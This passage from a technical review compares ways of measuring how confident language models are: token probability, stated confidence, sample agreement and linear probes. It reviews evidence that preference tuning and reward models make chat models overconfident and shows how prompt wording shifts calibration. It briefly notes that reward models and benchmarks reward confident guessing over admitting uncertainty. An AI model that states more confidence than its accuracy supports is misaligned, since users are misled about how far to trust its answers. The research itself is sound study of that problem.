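$$\text{semantic confidence}(x) = \max_k \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

This method adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, which solves the problem with the plain product. Nobody can list every possible response, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum from samples, using a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer. They then grade the most common short answer.

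Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how widely the responses spread. It equals $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of responses in group $k$. It is 0 when all the responses agree and 2.30 when ten responses give ten different answers. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.61, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.80, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94, although semantic confidence is 0.7 in all three cases. Entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so it has no ECE unless it is converted to a probability.

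"Self-consistency" usually means agreement among a model's sampled answers, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) uses it for the number of *correct* responses out of ten. That measure reached an AUROC of 0.999 on trivia questions, but it requires the answer key, so it can't be used when the answer is unknown.

### Access and cost

| Measure | Confidence in the example | Access needed | Extra work |
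|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.60 | token probabilities | none |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.70 | token probabilities | none |
| P(True) | 0.80 | token probabilities | one short request |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | text only | a few tokens, or one short request |
| Semantic confidence | 0.70 | text only | about ten responses, then grouping |

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites the lack of token probabilities from some commercial services as one reason to use sampling. Sampling requires more computation than the other methods, and small samples make its estimates imprecise. If the true share is 0.7, an estimate from ten responses has a standard deviation of 0.14.

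### Why the measures diverge

Token probability measures how likely a piece of text is after a particular prompt, so it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Stated confidence is also generated text, and it may not match the probabilities that produced the answer. Sample agreement measures how often the model gives the same answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer in all ten of ten samples.

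The differences can be large. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the average stated confidence of small instruction-tuned models was 25 to 60 points above their average token probability and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

### *Just Ask for Calibration*

The best-known comparison is *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work suggested that training on human feedback damaged the calibration of a model's probabilities, and the companies behind the most popular models often did not reveal those probabilities. The researchers therefore tested whether such models could state a useful confidence without being trained to do so.

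They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and Meta's open Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (school science) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A GPT model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

Their prompts for stated confidence varied in several ways:

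- One-stage prompts asked for the answer and its probability together, while two-stage prompts asked for the probability in a second turn.
- Top-*k* prompts asked for the two or four best guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable guess. The idea came from psychology, where considering alternatives reduces overconfidence.
- Linguistic prompts offered phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted these to numbers with a survey of 123 people or, alternatively, with the accuracy of each phrase on separate questions.
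- Chain-of-thought prompts asked for reasoning first, which did not noticeably improve calibration.

The comparison measure was the model's "conditional probability" of its answer. Tian and colleagues estimated it by drawing ten responses and grouping them by meaning, so it measures agreement among samples rather than token probability read directly from the model. They also estimated P(True) by sampling. The table gives the ECE of sample agreement and of two one-stage prompts on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, in that order.

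| Model | Sample agreement | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.256 / 0.451 | 0.068 / 0.234 / 0.389 | 0.054 / 0.065 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.219 / 0.445 | 0.024 / 0.201 / 0.350 | 0.041 / 0.056 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.216 / 0.432 | 0.049 / 0.265 / 0.440 | 0.075 / 0.151 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.181 / 0.409 | 0.072 / 0.204 / 0.345 | 0.072 / 0.048 / 0.274 |
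| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.266 / 0.405 | 0.071 / 0.196 / 0.386 | 0.069 / 0.105 / 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons with one guess and in 14 with four guesses. With four guesses, it at least halved the error in eight comparisons. On GPT-3.5, P(True) did worse than agreement on all three datasets. Phrases worked about as well as numbers, and fitting the phrases' values to separate questions lowered GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.082. This fitting requires questions with known answers, which the other prompts don't need.

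The prompt strongly affected calibration. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess and its confidence together, its ECE on SciQ was 0.234. When it stated its confidence in a second turn, its ECE rose to 0.340, which was worse than the agreement method's.

Stated confidence did less well on measures other than ECE. On TriviaQA, after temperature scaling, the four-guess prompt had a worse Brier score than agreement for all five models. The researchers also measured the accuracy of only the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff. For Claude 1 on SciQ, this was 0.786 with agreement but 0.663 with one stated guess, and Llama-2 also did worse on TriviaQA and SciQ. Much of the advantage of stated confidence therefore came from its general level, which temperature scaling can often correct, rather than from its ability to pick out errors.

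The sampling settings may also have put agreement at a disadvantage as a measure of the Claude models' confidence. Tian and colleagues used the default setting, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 70% probability. A token with a 70% probability is then chosen every time, so agreement can be 100% when the underlying probability is only 70%.

### Later comparisons

Later studies agree that the measures differ but disagree on which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes two results from 2024. Ni and colleagues found that token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that sample agreement was better than stated confidence.

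Kim and Kang's own experiment explains part of the conflict. They gave Tian's one-guess prompt to five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same three sources of questions and part of MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then computed the length-normalised probability of that same answer after different prompts. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

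| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probability had a lower average ECE than stated confidence in both contexts, the opposite of what a reader of Tian and colleagues might expect. Its AUROC was lower than stated confidence's in one context and higher in the other. Token probability's average ECE was nearly the same in both contexts, but the errors ran in opposite directions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always too high. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the measure with the lower ECE changed with the context.

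Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. A likely reason is that a chat model given a bare question tends to answer in a sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. If the score will be used to judge the model's own answers, Kim and Kang recommend computing token probability after the same prompt that produced the answer.

Another test was whether stated confidence responds to the content of an answer. When models rated answers supplied to them, they gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs, they gave both answers exactly the same confidence.

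*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a large difference in the other direction on mathematics. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE of token probability was between 0.68 and 0.75, while that of stated confidence was between 0.15 and 0.36. The models wrote out a solution before the final answer, so the answer mostly repeated the solution's result. This probably pushed the answer's token probability close to 1 even when the solution was wrong.

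Token probability has ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence when models answer multiple-choice questions directly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models without reasoning on two sets of such questions. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability and from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. When the paper tested reasoning models, however, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Tian and colleagues' result therefore holds for the large models, prompts and sampling method they used, but it does not show that stated confidence is generally better than token probability.

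### What stated confidence reflects inside the model

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for all their answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 TriviaQA questions, with a short request to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two never went below 50%. Five of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

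A second prompt, which used ten phrases instead of percentages, moved most models (five in all) away from the top of the scale, but their accuracy fell below 5%. This was probably because the prompt referred to "the answer above" without asking for an answer. Cacioli tested only these two prompts and always took the most probable token, so the clustering at the top of the scale may be weaker with other prompts or sampling settings.

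The models seem to have more information about their errors than these figures convey. Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these activations, called a linear probe, to predict, for example, whether an answer is right. In Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, and probes had AUROCs of up to 0.837. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested, and that the signal was clearest in the middle layers.

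Much of this information is also available in a model's outputs. The entropy of Gemma's first answer token, which needs no probe, had an AUROC of 0.701. When *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden activations to a combination of several output signals, AUROC rose by only 0.002 to 0.06.

Miao and Ungar investigated why a model's stated confidence does not reflect the information in its activations about its accuracy. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. The weights of each probe define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

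Two directions in such a large space are usually almost perpendicular by chance, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the signals are unusually separate. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The signals were still weakly correlated, at no more than 0.40 between their closest combinations.

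Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar used this to move each stated confidence towards the accuracy their probe predicted, which cut ECE on mathematics from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. The method requires access to the model's activations, as well as questions with known answers to train the probe.

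They also report that the two signals become opposed when one prompt asks a model to both solve a problem and rate its confidence. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the written reasoning cannot have caused the change, because their prompt asks for the rating first and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when the model forms its confidence. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose ECE on trivia was 0.12, much better than that of the small models. The crucial position was the line break just after the answer, before any request for a rating. When they replaced the activations there with those from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

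They then blocked information from reaching the position where the model writes its confidence. Blocking it from the question and answer had no more effect than a control, but blocking it from the line break after the answer changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with 10% for the control. The model apparently stores an evaluation there and retrieves it when asked. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability explained 10%.

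Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as a richer evaluation of the answer. Kumaran's later paper suggests that much of the extra information is not about correctness. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For token probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

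In the models without reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore partly measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Part of the link between stated confidence and the decision is expected, because the model generates both when asked to judge the same answer.

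Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high confidence ratings for wrong answers to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers of two 3-billion-parameter models. Replacing the activity of ten components with an average value lowered Llama's ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.018. The Brier score fell to 0.161, about what a model that is right 20% of the time would score by always giving 20% confidence. A gentler intervention had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so the intervention with the lowest ECE did not produce the most informative confidence ratings.

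## What instruction tuning does to calibration

Much of the interest in this question comes from a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, on part of the academic test MMLU. The confidence measure was the token probability of each answer letter. The base model was highly calibrated, but according to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly". A change in accuracy is an unlikely cause, since the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so the plots cannot show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

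Smaller open models show the same pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro. ECE rose in every pair. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy fell by less than two points. Accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.93 and 0.96 for the three largest tuned Gemma models, so if these models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 95%, even though their accuracy ranged from 30% to 48%.

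### Why pretraining tends to calibrate a model

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why base models are calibrated in the first place. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some questions a model puts 70% of its probability on responses with one meaning, and that this meaning is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of those responses by 6/7, and of all others by 4/3, would bring the model's confidence down to 60%. The average loss on these questions would change by

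$$-0.6\ln\tfrac{6}{7} - 0.4\ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx -0.023.$$

A simple rule ("when confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%") would thus have reduced the loss, so training should already have found it.

Their theorem makes the link between calibration and loss exact. Let $c(x)$ be the semantic confidence on question $x$ (the total probability of the most probable group of responses, $k^*$). An adjustment $\tau$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, and changes the probability of every response $z$ to

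$$\tilde p_\tau(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau(c(x))\,\mathbf{1}[B(z)=k^*]}}{1 - c(x) + c(x)\,e^{\tau(c(x))}},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if $z$ belongs to the top group and 0 otherwise. With $y$ for the reference answer, the theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if, for every $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \tilde p_\tau(y \mid x)\right].$$

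A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. This is because, among questions with confidence $c$, the slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$ equals $c$ minus the accuracy. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss (−0.44 in the example above). If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in $\tau$, no other value of $\tau$ can lower it. A more general version of this result covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

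### Two premises without a proof

The theorem does not say that any real model is calibrated. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further premises.

One premise is that after pretraining, no simple adjustment to the model's predictions would lower the loss further. They find this plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care about the error rate, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident. The existing proof supports a weaker claim, that if small networks can express an adjustment, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from it. The premise also has to hold on the test questions, not just on web text as a whole. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its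 questions draw on common misconceptions.

The other premise is that the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. A language model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to shift probability from the first token onwards, which requires an estimate of which answer its response will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates could make the adjustment with a small extra circuit, but their proof does not establish whether training would find that circuit.

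They tested this premise on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They attached a small component to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to give immediately the answers the model would eventually reach. Where the component could do this well, the model was well calibrated. Most of the failures came from chain-of-thought responses, where the theory predicts them because the answer depends on reasoning not yet written. The correlation therefore comes largely from the difference between responses with and without chain-of-thought reasoning.

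The broader test included over 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. It measured confidence by how much a model's 50 responses to each question agreed. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

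The study separates the effects of the tuning stages by comparing three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage and one training recipe.

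### Why rewards and preferences break the argument

Learning from rewards changes which answer probabilities are optimal for a model. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a kind of question, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and it gives the first with probability $q$. Cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.6$. If the model instead earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. A model that reaches this optimum gives the same answer in every sample, so its agreement is 100% and its accuracy 60%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) call this effect sharpening in *Know When You're Wrong*. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't apply to models trained on rewards, so it doesn't predict sharpening, and such a model could still turn out to be calibrated.

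DPO sharpens by a different route. From pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right),$$

where $r$ is a response's probability divided by its probability before DPO, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant the developer sets. Take two responses that start out equally probable, and let people prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\cdot) = 0.6$, which puts the odds between them at $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 58 to 1, so a 60% preference becomes a 98% probability. If the data contain only one comparison of the pair, the loss has no minimum at all and keeps falling as the gap widens.

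Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)} > P(y_w \succ y_l).$$

The left side is the model's relative probability for the preferred response, and the right side is the share of people who prefer it. They argue that the tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. Four models that they classify as preference-tuned had ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201. After further fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with known answers, their ECEs were between 0.024 and 0.065.

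That fix is useful, but it is weak evidence for the proposed cause of the overconfidence, because training on labelled questions would probably reduce it whatever the cause. Xiao and colleagues also chose the four models partly for their poor calibration, and mention that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

Sharpening concerns token probabilities and sample agreement, so it doesn't directly explain why tuned models *write* high confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) examines a possible explanation in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses during reinforcement learning. The study attached confidence scores to pairs of good and bad responses. When the same response appeared once with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and once with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version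 a higher reward, even when the response was bad.

When a reward model was retrained to prefer high confidence scores on good responses and low ones on bad responses, reinforcement learning with it gave Llama 3 8B an ECE on GSM8K 6.4 points lower than standard training did. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points, which may account for part of the drop in ECE. This experiment is better causal evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it changes the suspected cause.

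However, the model also became more overconfident in the standard training run, where no prompt asked for a confidence score. The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores is unlikely to have caused this directly, since there were few or no scores to reward. The reward model may also favour confident prose, and learning to write that way may lead the model to give higher confidence scores, but Leng and colleagues did not test this.

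Kalai and colleagues (2025), whom Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, point to a cause outside the training algorithm. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for benchmark scores favour models that guess.

### Separating the training from the chat format

Most comparisons of base and tuned models add a chat template at the same time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects with six open models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. Their ECEs were:

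| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised mean ECE by 0.131, and the template raised it by another 0.027. The paper gives these increases as 13.1% and 2.74%, but they are percentage points; relative to the base models, ECE more than tripled. Mean accuracy also rose, from 68.1% to 71.8% with tuning and 72.9% with the template added. Higher accuracy alone would lower an overconfident model's ECE, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy did. The mean Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232 over the same two steps.

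Individual models varied widely around these means. Without the template, tuning added 0.02 to the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 to that of Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, ECE rose more in the smaller model. The template's share of the effect is small, and it is slightly uncertain because the prompts with and without the template also differ a little in wording.

These figures appear to cover only the chosen answers, which matters for comparisons with other papers. The text describes them as covering all four options, but the Brier score for Gemma 3 4B is 0.416. At its accuracy of 58%, probabilities that add up to no more than 1 could not produce a score above 0.36. Scoring only the chosen answers, at nearly 100% confidence, would produce a score close to the reported one.

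### Confidence in the model's own turn

The same study found a second effect of the chat format. The researchers showed each tuned model a question with an answer already filled in, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Models were more confident in answers in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect.

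Their remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. The table gives the mean ECE across the six models, this time with all four options scored.

| Version and place of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, no template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
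| Tuned, user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

With P(True), this change recovers about half of the calibration lost in instruction tuning, and with phrases it gives better calibration than the base model had. It costs nothing and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

It is unclear how much better the resulting confidence is. Each model rated all four options in turn, so three out of four of the answers presented as its own were wrong, and most were answers it would not have given. In that design, anything that lowers confidence on every option lowers ECE. A model that gave every option 25% would have a Brier score of 0.188. After the move, the mean scores were 0.208, 0.352 and 0.181, and only the last is better than that. The study reports no AUROC, so it does not show whether the new ratings are better at identifying errors. For percentages and phrases, the wording of the question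 also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may have contributed.

The effect seems robust. It appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, where the models rated a single answer. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose ECE on MMLU was 8 to 11 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn.

On MMLU, the base models were well calibrated in their token probabilities, but their stated percentages had a mean ECE of 0.393 (see the base row of the table). The common claim that base models are calibrated holds for token probability and sample agreement, which the loss acts on, but not necessarily for the confidence a base model writes down.

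### Does all instruction tuning do harm?

There is evidence that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration, although the Mistral comparison suggests that it is safe and that the harm comes from preference training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after supervised tuning, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* reports it across languages. Both papers suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of different prompts more alike, which theory links to worse calibration on unfamiliar data. In both, label smoothing reduces the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. This method trains the model to give the token in the example somewhat less than 100% probability and to spread the rest over the other tokens.

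The theorem concerns loss on the questions being tested, so supervised tuning can cause overconfidence without contradicting it. A model tuned on general requests and then tested on MMLU has minimised its loss on different data. Xie and colleagues studied the opposite case. They further trained Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-tuned, in three ways on data from the same seven tasks on which they tested it.

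| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training on matching data calibrated the model very well and spread out its confidences. In a test on trivia, the original model gave 25% of its answers a confidence below 0.1 and 69% a confidence of 0.9 or higher. After supervised training, those shares fell to 2% and 16%.

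According to the abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. ECE fell under both methods, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Since the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment cannot show what a first round would do to a calibrated model, but it does show that neither method repaired the damage. The Mistral result is harder to reconcile with the others, because supervised tuning on general instructions did little harm there. The difference may be due to the measure, since the Mistral experiment used agreement between sampled free-text answers instead of the probability of an answer letter.

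Reinforcement learning doesn't in itself harm calibration either. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with a range of rewards. Qwen 2.5 3B was well calibrated when trained with rewards based on the Brier score, as expected from a proper scoring rule. Rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) based the reward on the model's own token probabilities, with no human labels, and improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

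The evidence therefore suggests that calibration depends more on the training objective, and on how closely the training data resemble the test questions, than on instruction tuning as such. Calibration varies accordingly among released models. Xie and colleagues also tested GLM-4 9B, a Chinese open chat model, as its developers released it. Its ECE on four classification tasks was between 0.016 and 0.086, compared with 0.154 to 0.357 for Gemma 3 4B. But when GLM-4 judged its own free-text answers to trivia questions, its ECE was 0.315.

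## How the wording of the request and the examples in the prompt change confidence

Users cannot change how a model was trained, but they can reword the request for confidence or put solved examples before the question. Many such changes lower calibration error. One explanation is that a good prompt draws on information the model has about its own errors. Another is that the prompt only makes the model state lower confidence, which reduces ECE for any overconfident model.

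AUROC helps to decide between these explanations. It stays the same if a prompt lowers every confidence equally, and rises if the prompt lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. The test is imperfect because a new prompt can also change the answers, and therefore which errors the confidence scores are used to detect.

### Templates for requesting a confidence

The table gives shortened versions of requests that do not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

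| Form | Request | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | "Answer the question and give the probability that your answer is correct." | Plain version, for comparison |
| Two turns | "Answer the question", followed later by "How likely is your answer to be correct?" | The model rates a finished answer |
| New conversation | "Here is a question and a possible answer. How likely is the answer to be correct?" | The model may not treat the answer as its own |
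| Phrase | "Answer, then choose: almost certain, likely, about even or unlikely." | People often express doubt in words |
| Range | "Answer, then give the lowest and highest probability that you are right." | A range leaves room for doubt |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses and a probability for each." | The alternatives compete for the same 100% |
| Role | "You are a cautious expert who avoids overclaiming. Answer and give your confidence." | The role may discourage automatic high figures |

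Asking for confidence in a second turn does not reliably improve calibration. In tests by Tian and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions. Asking in a new conversation looks more promising. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, call this self-probing and base it on the observation that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Of the five prompts they compared, it gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over the plain request. This fits the finding of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models assign less confidence to answers that appear outside their own turn.

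The choice of rating scale affects measured calibration because researchers must convert the ratings to probabilities, and they can do so in more than one way. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) lists prompts that ask for confidence categories and for ratings over several numerical ranges, some with filled-in examples so that different models keep to the format. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.80 if the researcher divides by 5, but 0.75 if 1 stands for 0% and 5 for 100%. If a model rates every answer 4 and is right 75% of the time, its ECE is 0.05 with the first conversion and 0 with the second, although its output is the same. When a model expresses confidence in phrases, researchers must likewise choose a probability for each phrase.

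Converting ratings to other numbers does not change AUROC if the conversion preserves their order. A coarse scale can lower AUROC by creating ties, and percentages have the same problem because models use so few of them. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which leaves only five common values.

### Several guesses and repeated samples

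The study by Xiong and colleagues was the first broad comparison of these methods. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B, on eight sets of questions ranging from arithmetic to law. With the plain request, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4, so even the best model's stated confidence only weakly distinguished its correct answers from its errors.

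They treated a confidence method as a prompt, a way to draw several responses and a rule for combining them. To draw the responses, they repeated the same prompt, paraphrased the question or added a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". They expected a model to keep a firm answer despite the hint and to be more likely to change an uncertain one. The table shows averages for GPT-3.5 over five of the question sets. The three methods with five responses measure agreement among the responses and also ask for step-by-step reasoning.

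| Method | Responses | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0.413 | 0.561 |
| Several guesses | 1 | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Same prompt repeated | 5 | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Paraphrased questions | 5 | 0.243 | 0.692 |
| Misleading hints | 5 | 0.173 | 0.696 |

Asking for several guesses more than halved ECE and raised AUROC by 0.09. AUROC rose on four of the five question sets and fell on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. Because a uniform reduction in confidence could not have raised AUROC, naming alternatives seems to have made GPT-3.5's confidence more informative about its errors. The gains were smaller for GPT-4, and no prompt was best across all models and question sets.

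Agreement among five responses had the highest AUROC, mainly because it reached 0.927 on GSM8K. On the other four datasets, which don't test arithmetic, it averaged 0.681, so it ranked answers only slightly better than a single response with several guesses, which averaged 0.669.

Xiong and colleagues also compared rules for combining five responses. Suppose three responses give Canberra as the capital of Australia, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two give Sydney, with 0.7 each. Plain agreement gives Canberra 3/5 = 0.60. Weighting each response by its stated confidence gives 2.6/4.0 = 0.65. Their third rule, Pair-Rank, ignores the stated numbers and uses the order of the guesses within each response. It looks for a probability $P$ for each answer such that, for any two answers $u$ and $v$,

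$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

comes as close as possible to the share of responses that rank $u$ above $v$.

With GPT-4 and the several-guesses prompt, the choice of rule affected how high the confidence scores were much more than how well they identified errors. Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 over six question sets, against 0.120 for plain agreement, but their average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.676 and 0.669. The paper describes the confidence-weighted rule as the best for ranking, and it had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets. However, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.41, which is worse than chance and brought its average down to that of plain agreement.

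### Rating wrong alternatives separately

When a model lists several guesses in one response, it can make their probabilities add up to 100% by arithmetic, so the total carries no information. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) avoids this by having the model rate each alternative in a separate request.

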